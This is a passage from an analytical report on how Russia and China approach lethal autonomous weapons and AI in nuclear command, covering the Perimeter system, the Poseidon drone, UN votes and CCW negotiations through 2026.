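The best defence of Perimeter is that it makes a hasty launch less tempting. A leader who receives a missile warning can launch at once or wait. Launching on a false warning would start a nuclear war, but a leader who waits when the warning is true may die before ordering retaliation. With Perimeter, retaliation would follow anyway, so the leader can wait until a weapon has actually exploded.

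Yarynich and another Soviet veteran, Alexander Zheleznyakov, gave this explanation to *Wired* magazine in 2009. Warfare Sims' blog post *Perimeter, again* quotes Zheleznyakov as saying that the purpose was "to cool down all these hotheads". On this account, the Soviets built Perimeter to restrain their own leaders as well as to deter the Americans. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009) takes its title from an objection in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, that a secret machine can't deter an enemy who has never heard of it. The veterans' account would answer this objection, because a secret machine can still reassure the leaders who own it.

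This logic holds only if leaders trust the machine and enough missiles survive the first strike, since a command rocket can't launch a destroyed missile. There is also little sign that Perimeter changed leaders' plans. Blair notes that the Soviets also adopted launch on warning, which means launching while enemy missiles are still in the air, and calls the policy accident-prone. The 2024 doctrine still lists data on a missile launch as a sufficient condition for considering nuclear use. If Perimeter had made waiting safe, Russia would have had less need to keep that option.

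In January 1995, Russian radar operators identified a Norwegian research rocket as a possible missile, and the alarm activated President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. Yeltsin did not order a launch, and the alarm passed within minutes. Perimeter, the semi-automatic nuclear retaliation system, had been on duty for ten years, but nothing suggests that it influenced his decision. Specialists disagree about how dangerous the episode was.

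Perimeter could also produce a false alarm, although its two automatic checks make one less likely. As an invented example, suppose that in a crisis the sensors have a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly reporting a nuclear explosion, and the links to the command have a 1 in 100 chance of failing by accident. If these faults are independent, the chance of both is 1 in 100,000. But a single event, such as a large accidental explosion near a command bunker, might cause a false report and also cut the links. If half of the events that cause false reports also cut the links, the chance of both faults is 1 in 2,000, which is fifty times greater.

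A real nuclear explosion could also mislead the system. If a Russian warhead went off by accident near Moscow, the sensors would correctly detect the explosion and the links might really fail, but the sensors could not identify who caused it. Unless the crew had other information, they might retaliate against a country that had done nothing.

Both sides in the Cold War saw lost signals as a possible sign of attack. Barrett writes in *Science & Global Security* that American commanders worried that saboteurs might have caused an unexplained sensor failure, and took the threat seriously enough to justify treating an outage during a nuclear crisis as evidence of attack. Soviet and Russian practice was somewhat similar, since an attack on key parts of the warning or command system could lead Russia to consider striking first.

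The 2024 doctrine keeps a related condition: Russia may consider nuclear use if an enemy disrupts critical state or military infrastructure whose loss would hamper a nuclear response. Conventional weapons can cause such disruption too. In May 2024, Ukrainian drones damaged an early-warning radar near Armavir in southern Russia. Russia didn't treat the attack as the start of a nuclear war, which suggests that people were interpreting the damage in context. An automated system that detected only the loss of the radar's signal would have had less information weighing against a nuclear response.

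Perimeter probably makes a hasty launch by a frightened leader somewhat less likely, but it creates a small chance of a launch that no leader ordered. It is most defensible if the crew can refuse and officials activate it only when an attack seems close, but outsiders cannot check either condition.

### Poseidon's journey after launch

Poseidon is a nuclear-powered underwater drone, or very large torpedo, with a nuclear warhead. A crewed submarine carries it. Under Russian doctrine, the president decides whether to use it, as with every other nuclear weapon, so no one disputes that a human must authorize the attack. Poseidon raises concerns about human control because it travels alone for so long after launch.

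It is reportedly 24 metres long, with a range of 10,000 kilometres and a maximum depth of 1,000 metres (Nilsen, 2026, *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time*). In October 2026, the Chinese news site ifeng cited Russian experts interviewed by the newspaper *Izvestia* who believe it can reach 110 to 130 kilometres an hour. At those speeds, it would cover its full range in between three and four days. At 20 kilometres an hour, it would be quieter but would take about three weeks.

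A ballistic missile can't be called back, but it arrives in about half an hour. Bombers take hours, and their crews can turn around. During a Poseidon's three-day journey, governments could agree a ceasefire or discover that the warning behind the launch was false. It is unknown whether anyone could then stop the drone. Ordinary radio hardly penetrates seawater, and even the extremely low frequencies that can reach submerged submarines carry very little information and don't reach 1,000 metres down. The drone might come up to receive signals at set times, but Russia has not said that it does.

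Dmitry Boltenkov, one of the *Izvestia* experts, suggested that Poseidon could also wait motionless in the ocean and start its mission when it received a signal. This would shorten the time between order and explosion, and a weapon that can receive an order to start could presumably receive one to stop. But a nuclear weapon would then lie unguarded in the sea for weeks or months. The Seabed Treaty of 1971, to which Russia is a party, bans placing nuclear weapons on the ocean floor outside a coastal zone, though Russia could argue that a vehicle able to move away is not fixed there.

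Whether Poseidon counts as an autonomous weapon also depends on its target. If the target is a port, people choose it before launch and the drone only has to navigate there. It would not be an autonomous weapon by the usual definition, because it does not select the target. But in October 2026 the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported that Vladimir Maltsev, who heads a Russian movement that supports the navy, had said Poseidon could also strike groups of ships. Ships moving at 30 knots can cover more than 4,000 kilometres in 80 hours. To hit them after a long journey, Poseidon would need either new information from outside or software that finds and selects them. With such software, it would be a nuclear-armed autonomous weapon by the usual definition.

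Russia's 2019 definition of lethal autonomous weapons excludes ordnance, so it would not cover Poseidon if Poseidon is a torpedo. It might cover Poseidon if the weapon is an unmanned underwater vehicle, which is what Russian sources generally call it.

Poseidon was not yet on combat duty in autumn 2026. In late October 2025 Putin announced a test in which a submarine launched the drone and the drone's reactor ran for a time. In July 2026 he said that Russia was moving towards finishing the weapon and putting it on duty. The *Khabarovsk*, the first of three submarines designed to carry Poseidon, began sea trials on 17 August 2026 and can reportedly carry six of the drones. Maltsev expected the submarine to join the fleet soon, but the *Izvestia* experts thought delivery would take another one or two years and that the first drones would begin duty in the ocean before 2030. The later dates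 seem more likely, since the *Khabarovsk* was originally due in 2020.

### Pledges of human control

In a 2022 paper for the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" nuclear decisions. The promise is fairly broad because "informing" includes the warning that a leader acts on. On 2 May 2024 Paul Dean, a US State Department official, said that Washington would welcome similar statements from China and Russia. China made a narrower statement with the United States that November, but Russia has made none.

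Russia could point to its doctrine, which already gives the president the decision to use nuclear weapons. That rule prevents a general from deciding, but it doesn't address a machine that produces the warning, recommends the response or acts after the president's death. In its 2025 paper on military AI, the Russian Federation listed "prioritizing the use of AI technology in gathering and processing information" for military decisions among its ways to reduce risk. That makes sense for a drone, because it keeps AI from firing the weapon, but in nuclear command, errors in the information may be the most dangerous kind.

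In autumn 2025 Mexico proposed a General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications, the systems that carry warnings to leaders and orders to weapons. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) describes it as the Assembly's first attempt to deal with the risks of using AI in these systems. The final text, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (UN General Assembly, 2025), demands human control and oversight of all such systems, whether or not they use AI. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies under which systems that use AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on using nuclear weapons.

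The difference between the two paragraphs matters for Perimeter, which dates from the 1980s and originally followed fixed rules. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a paper from RSIS, a Singaporean research school, takes AI in this context to mean systems trained on large datasets. That definition would exclude Perimeter, so the request for published policies would not apply to it, but the general demand for human control would. Perimeter would partly meet that demand if a duty crew could refuse to launch, but would violate it if the trigger were fully automatic.

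The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. It is not binding.

| Text | What humans must control | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-power statement, 2022 | All actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions | No matching pledge | No matching pledge |
| US-China statement, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No matching pledge | Made it |
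| General Assembly resolution, 2025 | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | Against | Abstained |

Russia's delegate gave three main reasons for its vote in committee on 30 October, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic record. The delegate said that states should not separate AI in nuclear systems from the wider subject of strategic stability, and that the discussion is so sensitive that it belongs mainly among states with nuclear weapons. As with autonomous weapons, Russia also called it premature to act before states had agreed on terms, in this case "artificial intelligence" and "human control".

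The second reason has some merit. Only nuclear-armed states know how their systems work, and China and the United States reached their statement without the General Assembly. But Russia could have made a similar statement with either of them, or alone. The third reason is weaker. A promise that a human will decide whether to launch excludes every machine from that decision, whether or not it counts as AI, so it doesn't need an agreed definition of AI. Definitions matter more for the wider demand for human control of whole communications systems, where it is harder to say how much oversight is enough.

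The United States, Britain and France also voted against the resolution, although they had made the broadest promise of human control, so a vote against it does not prove that a government wants machines to launch nuclear weapons. RSIS reports that the three countries objected because the text did not reflect the possible benefits of AI in nuclear command, and that China abstained for similar reasons. Unlike these countries, Russia had made no pledge of its own when it voted.

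The resolution put the subject on the agenda for the Assembly's 2026 session, but a state still has to propose the text of a new resolution. Russia could also answer the 2024 appeal without waiting for one, by declaring that a person must approve any launch through Perimeter. If Yarynich and Hoffman are right, the system already requires this approval.

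## How China and Russia voted and negotiated, 2018 to 2026

The CCW's expert group and conferences decide by consensus rather than by vote, so the record of what China and Russia did there from 2018 to 2022 is mostly papers and speeches. Both endorsed the eleven guiding principles, but China asked for a protocol and Russia argued against one. In 2023 the United Nations General Assembly also took up autonomous weapons. Its resolutions are not binding, but each government has to vote yes, vote no, abstain or stay away.

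### The General Assembly votes

A disarmament resolution goes first to the Assembly's First Committee, in which every member state has a seat, and some weeks later to the full Assembly. The totals below give votes in favour, votes against and abstentions.

| Resolution | Total | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, 2023 | 152–4–11 | Against | Abstained |
| Autonomous weapons, 2024 | 166–3–15 | Against | Not against |
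| Military AI, 2024 | 159–2–5 | Against | Not against |
| Autonomous weapons, 2025 | 164–6–7 | Against | Abstained |
| Military AI, 2025 | 167–5–5 | Against | Almost certainly in favour |
| Autonomous weapons, October 2026 (committee) | 163–5–9 | Against | Not against |

In the 2023 committee vote, Computer Weekly listed Russia among five opponents and China among eight states that abstained. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) gives the Assembly total for that year. In 2024 only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* reports 161 states in favour in committee that year, and the number rose to 166 in the Assembly. An online post, *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, attributes the increase to five more states, including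 Botswana and Grenada, recording a yes vote. Small changes in the totals are therefore weak evidence of a change in opinion.

For 2025, UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* names every state that opposed or abstained. China abstained on autonomous weapons. On military AI it is in neither group, and since it voted on autonomous weapons at the same meeting, it was almost certainly present and in favour. (Anyone checking the UN's catalogue entry for the autonomous weapons resolution will find China and Russia listed as additional sponsors. That must be a cataloguing error, because neither voted for it.)

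China's vote in October 2026 is less clear. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) lists the five opponents as Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States, so China voted in favour, abstained or was absent. A vote in favour would have been a clear step beyond its abstention a year earlier, because the resolution asked the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument".

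Russia kept voting against, but the other opponents changed. India voted against in 2023 but not in 2025, when the United States and Israel joined the opponents.

Russia's objections grew too. In 2023 its delegate announced votes against four paragraphs and the whole text, according to the UN's verbatim record. In 2024 Russia voted against ten paragraphs and told the committee that the resolution had the "unacceptable goal" of undermining the Geneva talks. This was a reasonable complaint about a text that set up consultations in New York. It doesn't explain Russia's later votes very well, because Russia was then opposing texts that supported progress in Geneva, the forum it said it was protecting. In 2025 the Assembly asked the CCW parties to finish their own draft there, and in 2026 it asked them to negotiate there.

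China abstained in 2025 on a resolution that called for work "with a view to future negotiations", although it has said since 2016 that it wants a protocol. It may have disliked the General Assembly's involvement, thought negotiations premature, or expected them to cover more weapons than its five characteristics do.

### The control provisions of December 2025

The expert group was meanwhile drafting a "rolling text" of the wording on which states had provisionally agreed. The version dated 18 December, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), defines a LAWS as a weapon that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The definition applies even if a human has set the target's parameters or an army uses the weapon only to destroy objects.

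That is much wider than either state's own definition. The colonel's drone that searches a rectangle for armoured vehicles would count as a LAWS, although Russia excluded drones in 2019. A munition that seeks out artillery but does not learn would also count, although China's five characteristics exclude it.

On human control, the draft calls "context-appropriate human judgement and control" necessary for lawful use. States "should" ensure it through five measures:

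- They operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations and gives "due regard" to ethics.
- They make sure its users can anticipate and control its effects, including by limiting target types, duration, area and the number of attacks.
- They prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission without a human, for instance through real-time learning.
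- They make sure someone can deactivate it in time, or that it can destroy or disable itself.
- They keep it within a defined perimeter and use it only against "military objects".

Several of these measures are on Russia's own list of eight means of control, but the draft turns them from options into a common standard, which Russia opposes.

The draft is more lenient than China's 2022 paper on suspending weapons and stricter on self-learning. China wanted people to be able to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time. Under the draft, a munition that has lost its radio link could comply if it disarmed itself. China treats self-learning as one of five features that together make a weapon unacceptable, whereas the draft restricts it in every autonomous weapon.

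The last measure may be stricter than intended. Soldiers are lawful targets but not objects, so on a literal reading armies should never use such weapons against people. Perhaps the negotiators meant "military objectives", the usual legal term, which can include soldiers.

The draft also prohibits any use of inherently indiscriminate weapons, or of weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires. States would refrain from making, stockpiling or transferring weapons they could not use lawfully, apart from a few for training and countermeasures. China's 2018 proposal had covered only use.

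### The last session of the expert group

The group's final session under its mandate ran from 31 August to 4 September 2026, according to the UN's transcript of the opening. On the last day, Reuters reported that a majority supported the latest draft but that the United States and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions. Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that the American position had hardened over six months and that Washington had made formal diplomatic approaches to at least six countries about the text. The Russian mission did not comment.

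Before the evening's bargaining, the chair put an explanation of the new definition on the record. The definition depended on what a weapon "is capable of", not on its main function or its designers' purpose. The group had considered proposals based on purpose and function and had not adopted them, according to the UN's automatic transcript. The chair also distinguished two kinds of target:

- *A specific group*, which the people planning the attack have picked out themselves, such as a particular formation of vehicles.
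- *A category or class*, within which the weapon decides what to attack.

If an officer sees six trucks leave a depot and sends a munition after those six, this use apparently falls outside the definition as the chair explained it, even if the munition chooses which truck to hit. If the officer sends it to find trucks in general along the same road, the definition covers it. This distinction is sensible because a human has seen the possible targets only in the first case.

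Turkey then said it would accept the report only on the understanding that the words on control and judgement created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control. It also said the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument. Russia had made much the same points in its own papers.

The chair asked delegates to "stop the clock" and return at 7.30 in the evening. Diplomats do this when they expect to miss a deadline and want the record to show that they met it. The UN's transcript of a later preparatory meeting dates the report's adoption to Friday 4 September, but delegates finished in the early hours of the 5th.

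*The Washington Post* described that night on 26 September, citing documents it had seen and three people with knowledge of the talks. According to Xinhua's summary of the story, the United Nations switched off its cameras and civil society observers left the room. The American and Russian delegations each brought about ten lawyers, nearly twice as many people as most other delegations had, and the edits came too fast for smaller delegations to follow. Both countries pushed to remove clauses that required weapons to work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, that asked users to consider ethics, and that required humans to review AI-identified targets before a strike.

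Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists more changes and also names Russia and the United States. The table compares both accounts with the December draft.

| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Final report of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | Removed |
| Which law applies to control | International law, "in particular" humanitarian law | Humanitarian law only |
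| Design and development | States must take the rules into account | References removed |
| Predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability | None of these words | Removed after states added them in 2026 |
| Human review of targets | A human assesses legal obligations, including the effects of target selection | A clause requiring review before a strike removed |
| Human control and judgement | Necessary for lawful use | Still necessary for lawful use |
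| Weapons that cannot comply with the law | Prohibitions and restrictions | Restrictions kept |

Among the deletions, ethics, the wider reference to international law, and design and development had all been in the December draft, which states had provisionally accepted. Predictability and reliability must have been added between January and September, so deleting them brought the text roughly back to the December version on this point. That version already called for users to be able to anticipate a weapon's effects, which partly overlaps with predictability and reliability.

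Losing the clause on reviewing targets weakens human control the most, if the clause meant what the *Post*'s description suggests. The December draft required only a legal assessment, which can take place before launch, whereas a review before each strike would give someone a chance to notice people queuing for water beside the tank.

Russia got much of what it wanted. In its June 2026 paper it had called reliability, explainability and traceability subjective and non-legal, and all three words were dropped from the report. But Russia also made two concessions. In 2025 it had rejected "context-appropriate human control and judgement", yet in September 2026 it joined a consensus that human control and judgement are required. It also accepted a definition of LAWS after years of arguing that states lacked one. The report is not binding, so neither concession obliges Russia to change a weapon,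 but both make it harder to argue that the talks have no agreed starting point.

In June, President Trump ordered a revision of the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, which contains several provisions similar to the deleted ones. The United States may not have wanted to endorse such provisions in Geneva before revising its own directive.

Neither Xinhua's summary of the *Post* story nor Human Rights Watch attributes any deletion to China or says it defended any clause. China joined the consensus on the shortened text. Some of the deletions brought the report closer to China's old preference for restricting only use, because they removed references to design and development, but that isn't evidence that China asked for them. Xinhua reported in its headline that both the United States and Russia had weakened the safety clauses, so Chinese state media were at least willing to report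 Russia's part.

### Observers and a proposed protocol

After the September session, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties. That 55 per cent majority would be enough in the General Assembly, but the CCW requires consensus.

Two proposals for a negotiating mandate followed. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. On 23 October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by the end. Løvold noted that Russia and the United States preferred open-ended "discussions" and voluntary "guidelines".

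The review conference opened on 16 November with an argument about who could attend and on what terms, and Russia blocked the agenda. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) attributes the disruption to a dispute over the rights of observers, who include the Red Cross and campaign groups.

Russia had used this tactic before. In November 2023 its objection to observers forced the parties to hold their whole annual meeting informally and negotiate the outcome behind closed doors, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting of high contracting parties concludes with lowest common denominator outcomes*. A year later Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure unless the other parties restricted observers, as Varella (2024) describes in *CCW Report, Vol. 12, No. 4*. The dispute uses up time in a five-day conference, and restricting observers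 leaves fewer witnesses to what each government asks for, though the dispute is not about autonomous weapons as such.

Secretary-General António Guterres urged the delegates by video to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). By midweek, Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states in favour of one (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). About a dozen states backed a one-year deadline.

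### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The mandate then lost most of its content in under two days. Løvold gives the fullest public account of the drafting in a newsletter from Lex International. The organisation campaigns for new law, so the account's judgements are partisan, but its quotations show how the wording changed.

| Time | Proposed task |
|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
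| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" to "specify" and "codify" existing law, with new rules "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | A "protocol", then an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
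| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The states that wanted a treaty made most of these concessions to win over Russia and the United States. By two in the morning they had given up any promise that the result would be binding. Russia still refused, reportedly objecting to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions".

The second objection is odd, because nearly the same words are in the CCW's full title. Russia was refusing to let a CCW body work on the kind of rules the convention exists to produce. In Russia's view, the law already contains the necessary prohibitions, and a mandate that named them would imply that states needed more. According to Sputnik's Chinese service, the conference's president said after the words were removed that the work would still clarify which weapons humanitarian law prohibits and which ones states may regulate.

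The CCW mandate is weak because the word "instrument" is ambiguous. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report, says that the conference left the question of legal force to the expert group's recommendation. The group needs consensus to make that recommendation too. The verb "elaborate" is not necessarily weaker than "negotiate". In 2019 the General Assembly adopted a Russian-sponsored resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced a treaty.

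Delegates told one another informally that Russia was playing a two-level game, in which negotiators cite limits set at home to win concessions abroad. The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said that Moscow had sent no instructions allowing the delegation to agree to negotiations of any kind. That may well have been true, but Schialer's proposal had been public for almost four weeks, so Moscow had plenty of time to send different instructions.

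Russia has said little publicly to explain its position. Its Geneva mission did not respond when Løvold asked about Schialer's proposal in October. Sputnik's report on the outcome said that 128 parties had agreed to start work on an international document and finish it within two years. It mentioned disagreements among states and the need for full consensus, but no Russian objections.

Løvold concludes that Russia and the United States got what they had sought. That is mostly right, since either can veto a binding text in 2028. But Russia had wanted only discussions, and the new mandate is to produce an instrument by a deadline, whereas the previous one was to formulate "elements of an instrument". ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" while conceding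 that the glass might be half empty. Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, called it "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

### China and "when conditions are ripe"

*The Guardian* reported in 2026 that China was willing to accept a protocol, and no published account of the conference contradicts this. Løvold blames Russia and the United States for the weaker wording and mentions no objection from China. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also names Russia and the United States.

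China risked little by expressing willingness, however. Russia and the United States were expected to oppose negotiations, so China could assume that nobody would hold it to that position. China might also have gladly accepted a protocol that banned weapons with its five characteristics, but refused one that covered every munition able to choose its own target.

China also qualifies its support for a treaty by saying that states should conclude one "when conditions are ripe". It is unclear from the phrase which conditions must be met or who decides when they are. The phrase has at least three plausible readings, and events in 2026 affected them differently.

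If China means that states must first agree what they are regulating, the September report largely met that condition. States adopted a working definition by consensus, though they can still change it. But this definition covers far more weapons than China's does. A treaty based on it would require China to regulate more of its own arsenal, so agreement on the definition might make China less eager to sign.

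On another reading, the major military powers must be ready to join a treaty. China has a good reason to want this, since it would gain little from limiting its own drones if the United States and Russia did not limit theirs. That condition became less likely to be met. The United States opposed the Assembly's resolutions in both 2025 and 2026. After the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, on the fourth day of the conference, Washington described an understanding on human involvement in military decisions, but it still did not support a treaty.

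The condition might also reflect a fear that rules written too early in the technology's development would fit the wrong weapons. This was easier to argue in 2018 than in 2026. By then, Ukrainian investigators were taking apart Russian drones that had apparently chosen their own targets, so negotiators could discuss existing weapons.

China does not seem to have announced that conditions are now ripe, or that it has dropped this requirement. If *The Guardian* is right, China was prepared in November to let negotiations on a protocol begin, which implies that it thought conditions were good enough for talks. That would be a real change from its abstention in 2025, but the requirement applies to concluding a treaty rather than to starting negotiations. China can take part in drafting until 2028 and still decide then that conditions are not ripe.

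Because Russia refused the two-o'clock text, China did not have to say more. If the text had passed, China would have entered talks on "prohibitions and restrictions", probably starting from the September definition, and would soon have had to accept that definition or argue again for its own five characteristics. China will face the same choice when the expert group works on the new instrument, but the group's mandate lets China put it off for up to two years.

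## Whether China and Russia form a bloc

Russia's refusal to let the CCW "negotiate" in November 2026 was convenient for China. It is tempting to conclude that the two governments work as a bloc, but "bloc" could mean at least three things:

- *Coordination*: Chinese and Russian officials agree in advance what to propose and what to oppose.
- *The same position*: the two governments would answer the main questions in the same way, even if they had never discussed them.
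- *The same effect*: the two want different things, but either policy would leave the same weapons unregulated.

Any of these can be true without the others. For example, officials may meet regularly and still disagree, and rival states may want to delete the same clause.

### Promises to coordinate

In their joint statements, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin at first discussed AI only in general terms and later added its military uses. The *Russia-China Joint Statement on International Relations, February 4, 2022* (USC US-China Institute, 2022) said the two leaders attached great importance to AI governance and were ready for more "dialogue and contacts".

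In a May 2024 statement, China and Russia called for "proper handling of the military application of AI". They also agreed to consult regularly and to coordinate their positions when international bodies discuss AI regulation. Their ambassadors to the United Nations had the statement circulated there (Fu and Nebenzia, 2024, *Letter dated 4 June 2024*).

Lethal autonomous weapons came up a year later in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement by the People’s Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (2025). The presidents noted a need for further cooperation on military AI, "primarily" in the CCW's expert group. They repeated this in Beijing in May 2026, according to the machine translation in Friends of Socialist China's *China and Russia agree joint statement on Further Strengthening Comprehensive Strategic Cooperation*.

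These promises are fairly weak by the two governments' own standards. In the 2022 statement, they said they were willing to "speak with one voice" in a United Nations working group on information security, and mentioned a joint draft convention on cybercrime. They also have a joint draft treaty against weapons in outer space. On autonomous weapons they have promised to cooperate, which they could do while still voting differently.

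Officials have also held talks on military AI. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *On Russian-Chinese consultations regarding the use of AI technologies* (2024) describes a meeting in Beijing on 1 February 2024, where officials from several agencies compared doctrines and paid particular attention to "coordination of actions" in the expert group. The ministry said the meeting confirmed the "proximity" of the two countries' approaches. Senior arms control officials met again in Moscow on 20 November 2025, and the ministry reported a "high level of mutual understanding", according to TASS's *Russia, China hold consultations on military applications of AI*.

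Both descriptions of how well the talks went come from Russia. The Decoder's *Russia and China discuss military use of artificial intelligence* notes that the Chinese statement on the 2024 meeting did not mention military AI. Russia had reason to publicize its closeness to China, since only Belarus and North Korea voted with it against that year's resolution on autonomous weapons. China also wanted other states to see it as a supporter of a treaty, which gave it reason to say less.

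The votes around the Moscow meeting suggest that any coordination between China and Russia was loose. On 6 November 2025, two weeks before the meeting, Russia voted against a resolution on autonomous weapons in the General Assembly's First Committee while China abstained, as Mako notes in the Lieber Institute article on China. Eleven days after the meeting, Russia again voted against and China again abstained in a vote on AI in nuclear command.

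A joint paper or a shared amendment in Geneva would be much better evidence of coordination than a promise to cooperate. Neither appears in the presidents' passages on AI or in the Russian accounts of the two consultations. Those accounts are short, though, and officials could agree privately on which clauses each would oppose.

The two governments consult each other about the expert group, but there is no good public evidence that they decide together what to do in it.

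### Six questions compared

| Question | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| What is a lethal autonomous weapon? | A weapon with all five characteristics, including indiscriminate effect and self-learning | A crewless system, other than a munition, that works without any involvement of the operator |
| Should there be a treaty? | Yes, a binding one, "when conditions are ripe" | No, existing law is enough |
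| Who sets the standard of human control? | Each state, for weapons outside the ban, but people must be able to suspend them | Each state |
| Which forum? | The CCW | The CCW |
| What role should ethics have? | States may write ethical norms together | Humanity and public conscience cannot justify a ban by themselves |
| Is there a pledge on nuclear decisions? | Yes, with the United States in 2024 | None, though doctrine reserves the decision for the president |

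The two governments agree most closely on where to discuss autonomous weapons and on national discretion. Both favor the CCW partly because it includes the major military powers and gives each of them a veto. In October 2025, Moscow called it "counterproductive" to move the discussion elsewhere, according to Mako's Lieber Institute article on Russia. Both governments also want to choose their own methods of control, and neither has offered to let outsiders check those methods.

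China's and Russia's definitions of autonomous weapons are both narrow but exclude different weapons. A future ground robot that patrols without an operator and shoots only at armed soldiers would fit Russia's definition but not China's, because it discriminates between targets. A missile that attacked anything in its path, taught itself new functions and had no off switch might fit China's definition, but Russia would exclude it as a munition. Two governments working from a common text would probably not have produced such different wording.

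China and Russia also talk about human control differently. Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* quotes a Russian diplomat who told a United Nations debate in May 2023 that many delegations' priority was human control, but that Russia's priorities were "somewhat different". Chinese diplomats would be unlikely to say this, because "human control" is China's standard phrase.

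A similar contrast appeared in June 2026. China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told a United Nations meeting that the "responsible" military use of AI mattered for humanity's common security, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). Russia rejected the word "responsible" in a paper the same month. But Shen also called military AI an irreversible trend, so the two governments may differ more in vocabulary than in what they expect their armed forces to buy. Neither government joined the declaration at the 2026 summit on responsible military AI, as Hiebert points out.

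China and Russia disagree most sharply over a binding ban on autonomous weapons, and their joint statements make Russia's position harder to explain. In 2025 and 2026, the two presidents called for negotiations "as soon as possible" on a legally binding treaty to keep weapons out of space. They also want a binding protocol, with verification, to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention. Russia therefore has no general objection to preventive treaties or to adding specific rules to existing law.

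Military interest seems a better explanation than legal principle. The presidents' main complaint about space is the American "Golden Dome" missile defence programme, which includes interceptors in orbit. A space treaty would restrict a weapon Russia fears, whereas a treaty on autonomous weapons could restrict drones it is already using in Ukraine. This doesn't refute Russia's legal arguments, but it suggests that Russia would find a way around them if it wanted a treaty.

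### Different policies, the same weapons

Even if China and Russia disagree about a treaty, either policy might give little or no new protection to people within range of an autonomous munition. The later V2Us, for example, had no modem and apparently searched for vehicles by themselves. Russia's policy is to have no treaty and let the state that owns such a munition decide how to control it. China wants a treaty, but its proposed ban wouldn't cover the munition, which seeks particular targets and, as far as anyone knows, doesn't learn in flight. China would like people to be able to suspend such a weapon, but it leaves each country to choose its own measures.

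This argument is right about most weapons now in use. But it equates a treaty that has a narrow ban with no treaty at all, and it doesn't account for which government's policy stopped the talks. The table shows what each combination would probably have led to, generously assuming that the United States and every other state would have agreed.

| | China insists on its five characteristics | China accepts the wider September definition |
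|---|---|---|
| Russia blocks | No protocol | No protocol |
| Russia consents | A protocol that bans almost nothing, or deadlock | A protocol covering many existing weapons |

Russia can block a protocol whatever China chooses, and its veto was enough by itself to prevent a treaty in 2026. If Russia consents, China's choice decides how much the protocol covers, but so far China's definition has only limited what China proposes.

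States could also strengthen a narrow protocol later, as they did with the CCW's 1980 protocol on landmines, which they made considerably stricter in 1996. Russia's policy would leave them with no protocol on autonomous weapons to strengthen. But amending a CCW protocol takes consensus in practice, so China could keep a treaty limited to the five characteristics indefinitely.

China's insistence on keeping the talks in the CCW is a better reason to say that the two policies have the same effect, because it helps to preserve Russia's veto as well as China's. Løvold concluded after the November conference that states serious about new rules would have to pursue them elsewhere. In another forum, a majority could write a treaty without Russia's consent, as states did in 1997 with the anti-personnel landmine treaty, which neither China nor Russia joined. China does have a respectable reason to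 prefer the CCW, since a treaty without the major military powers would leave out many of the armies most likely to use these weapons.

### Russia and the United States

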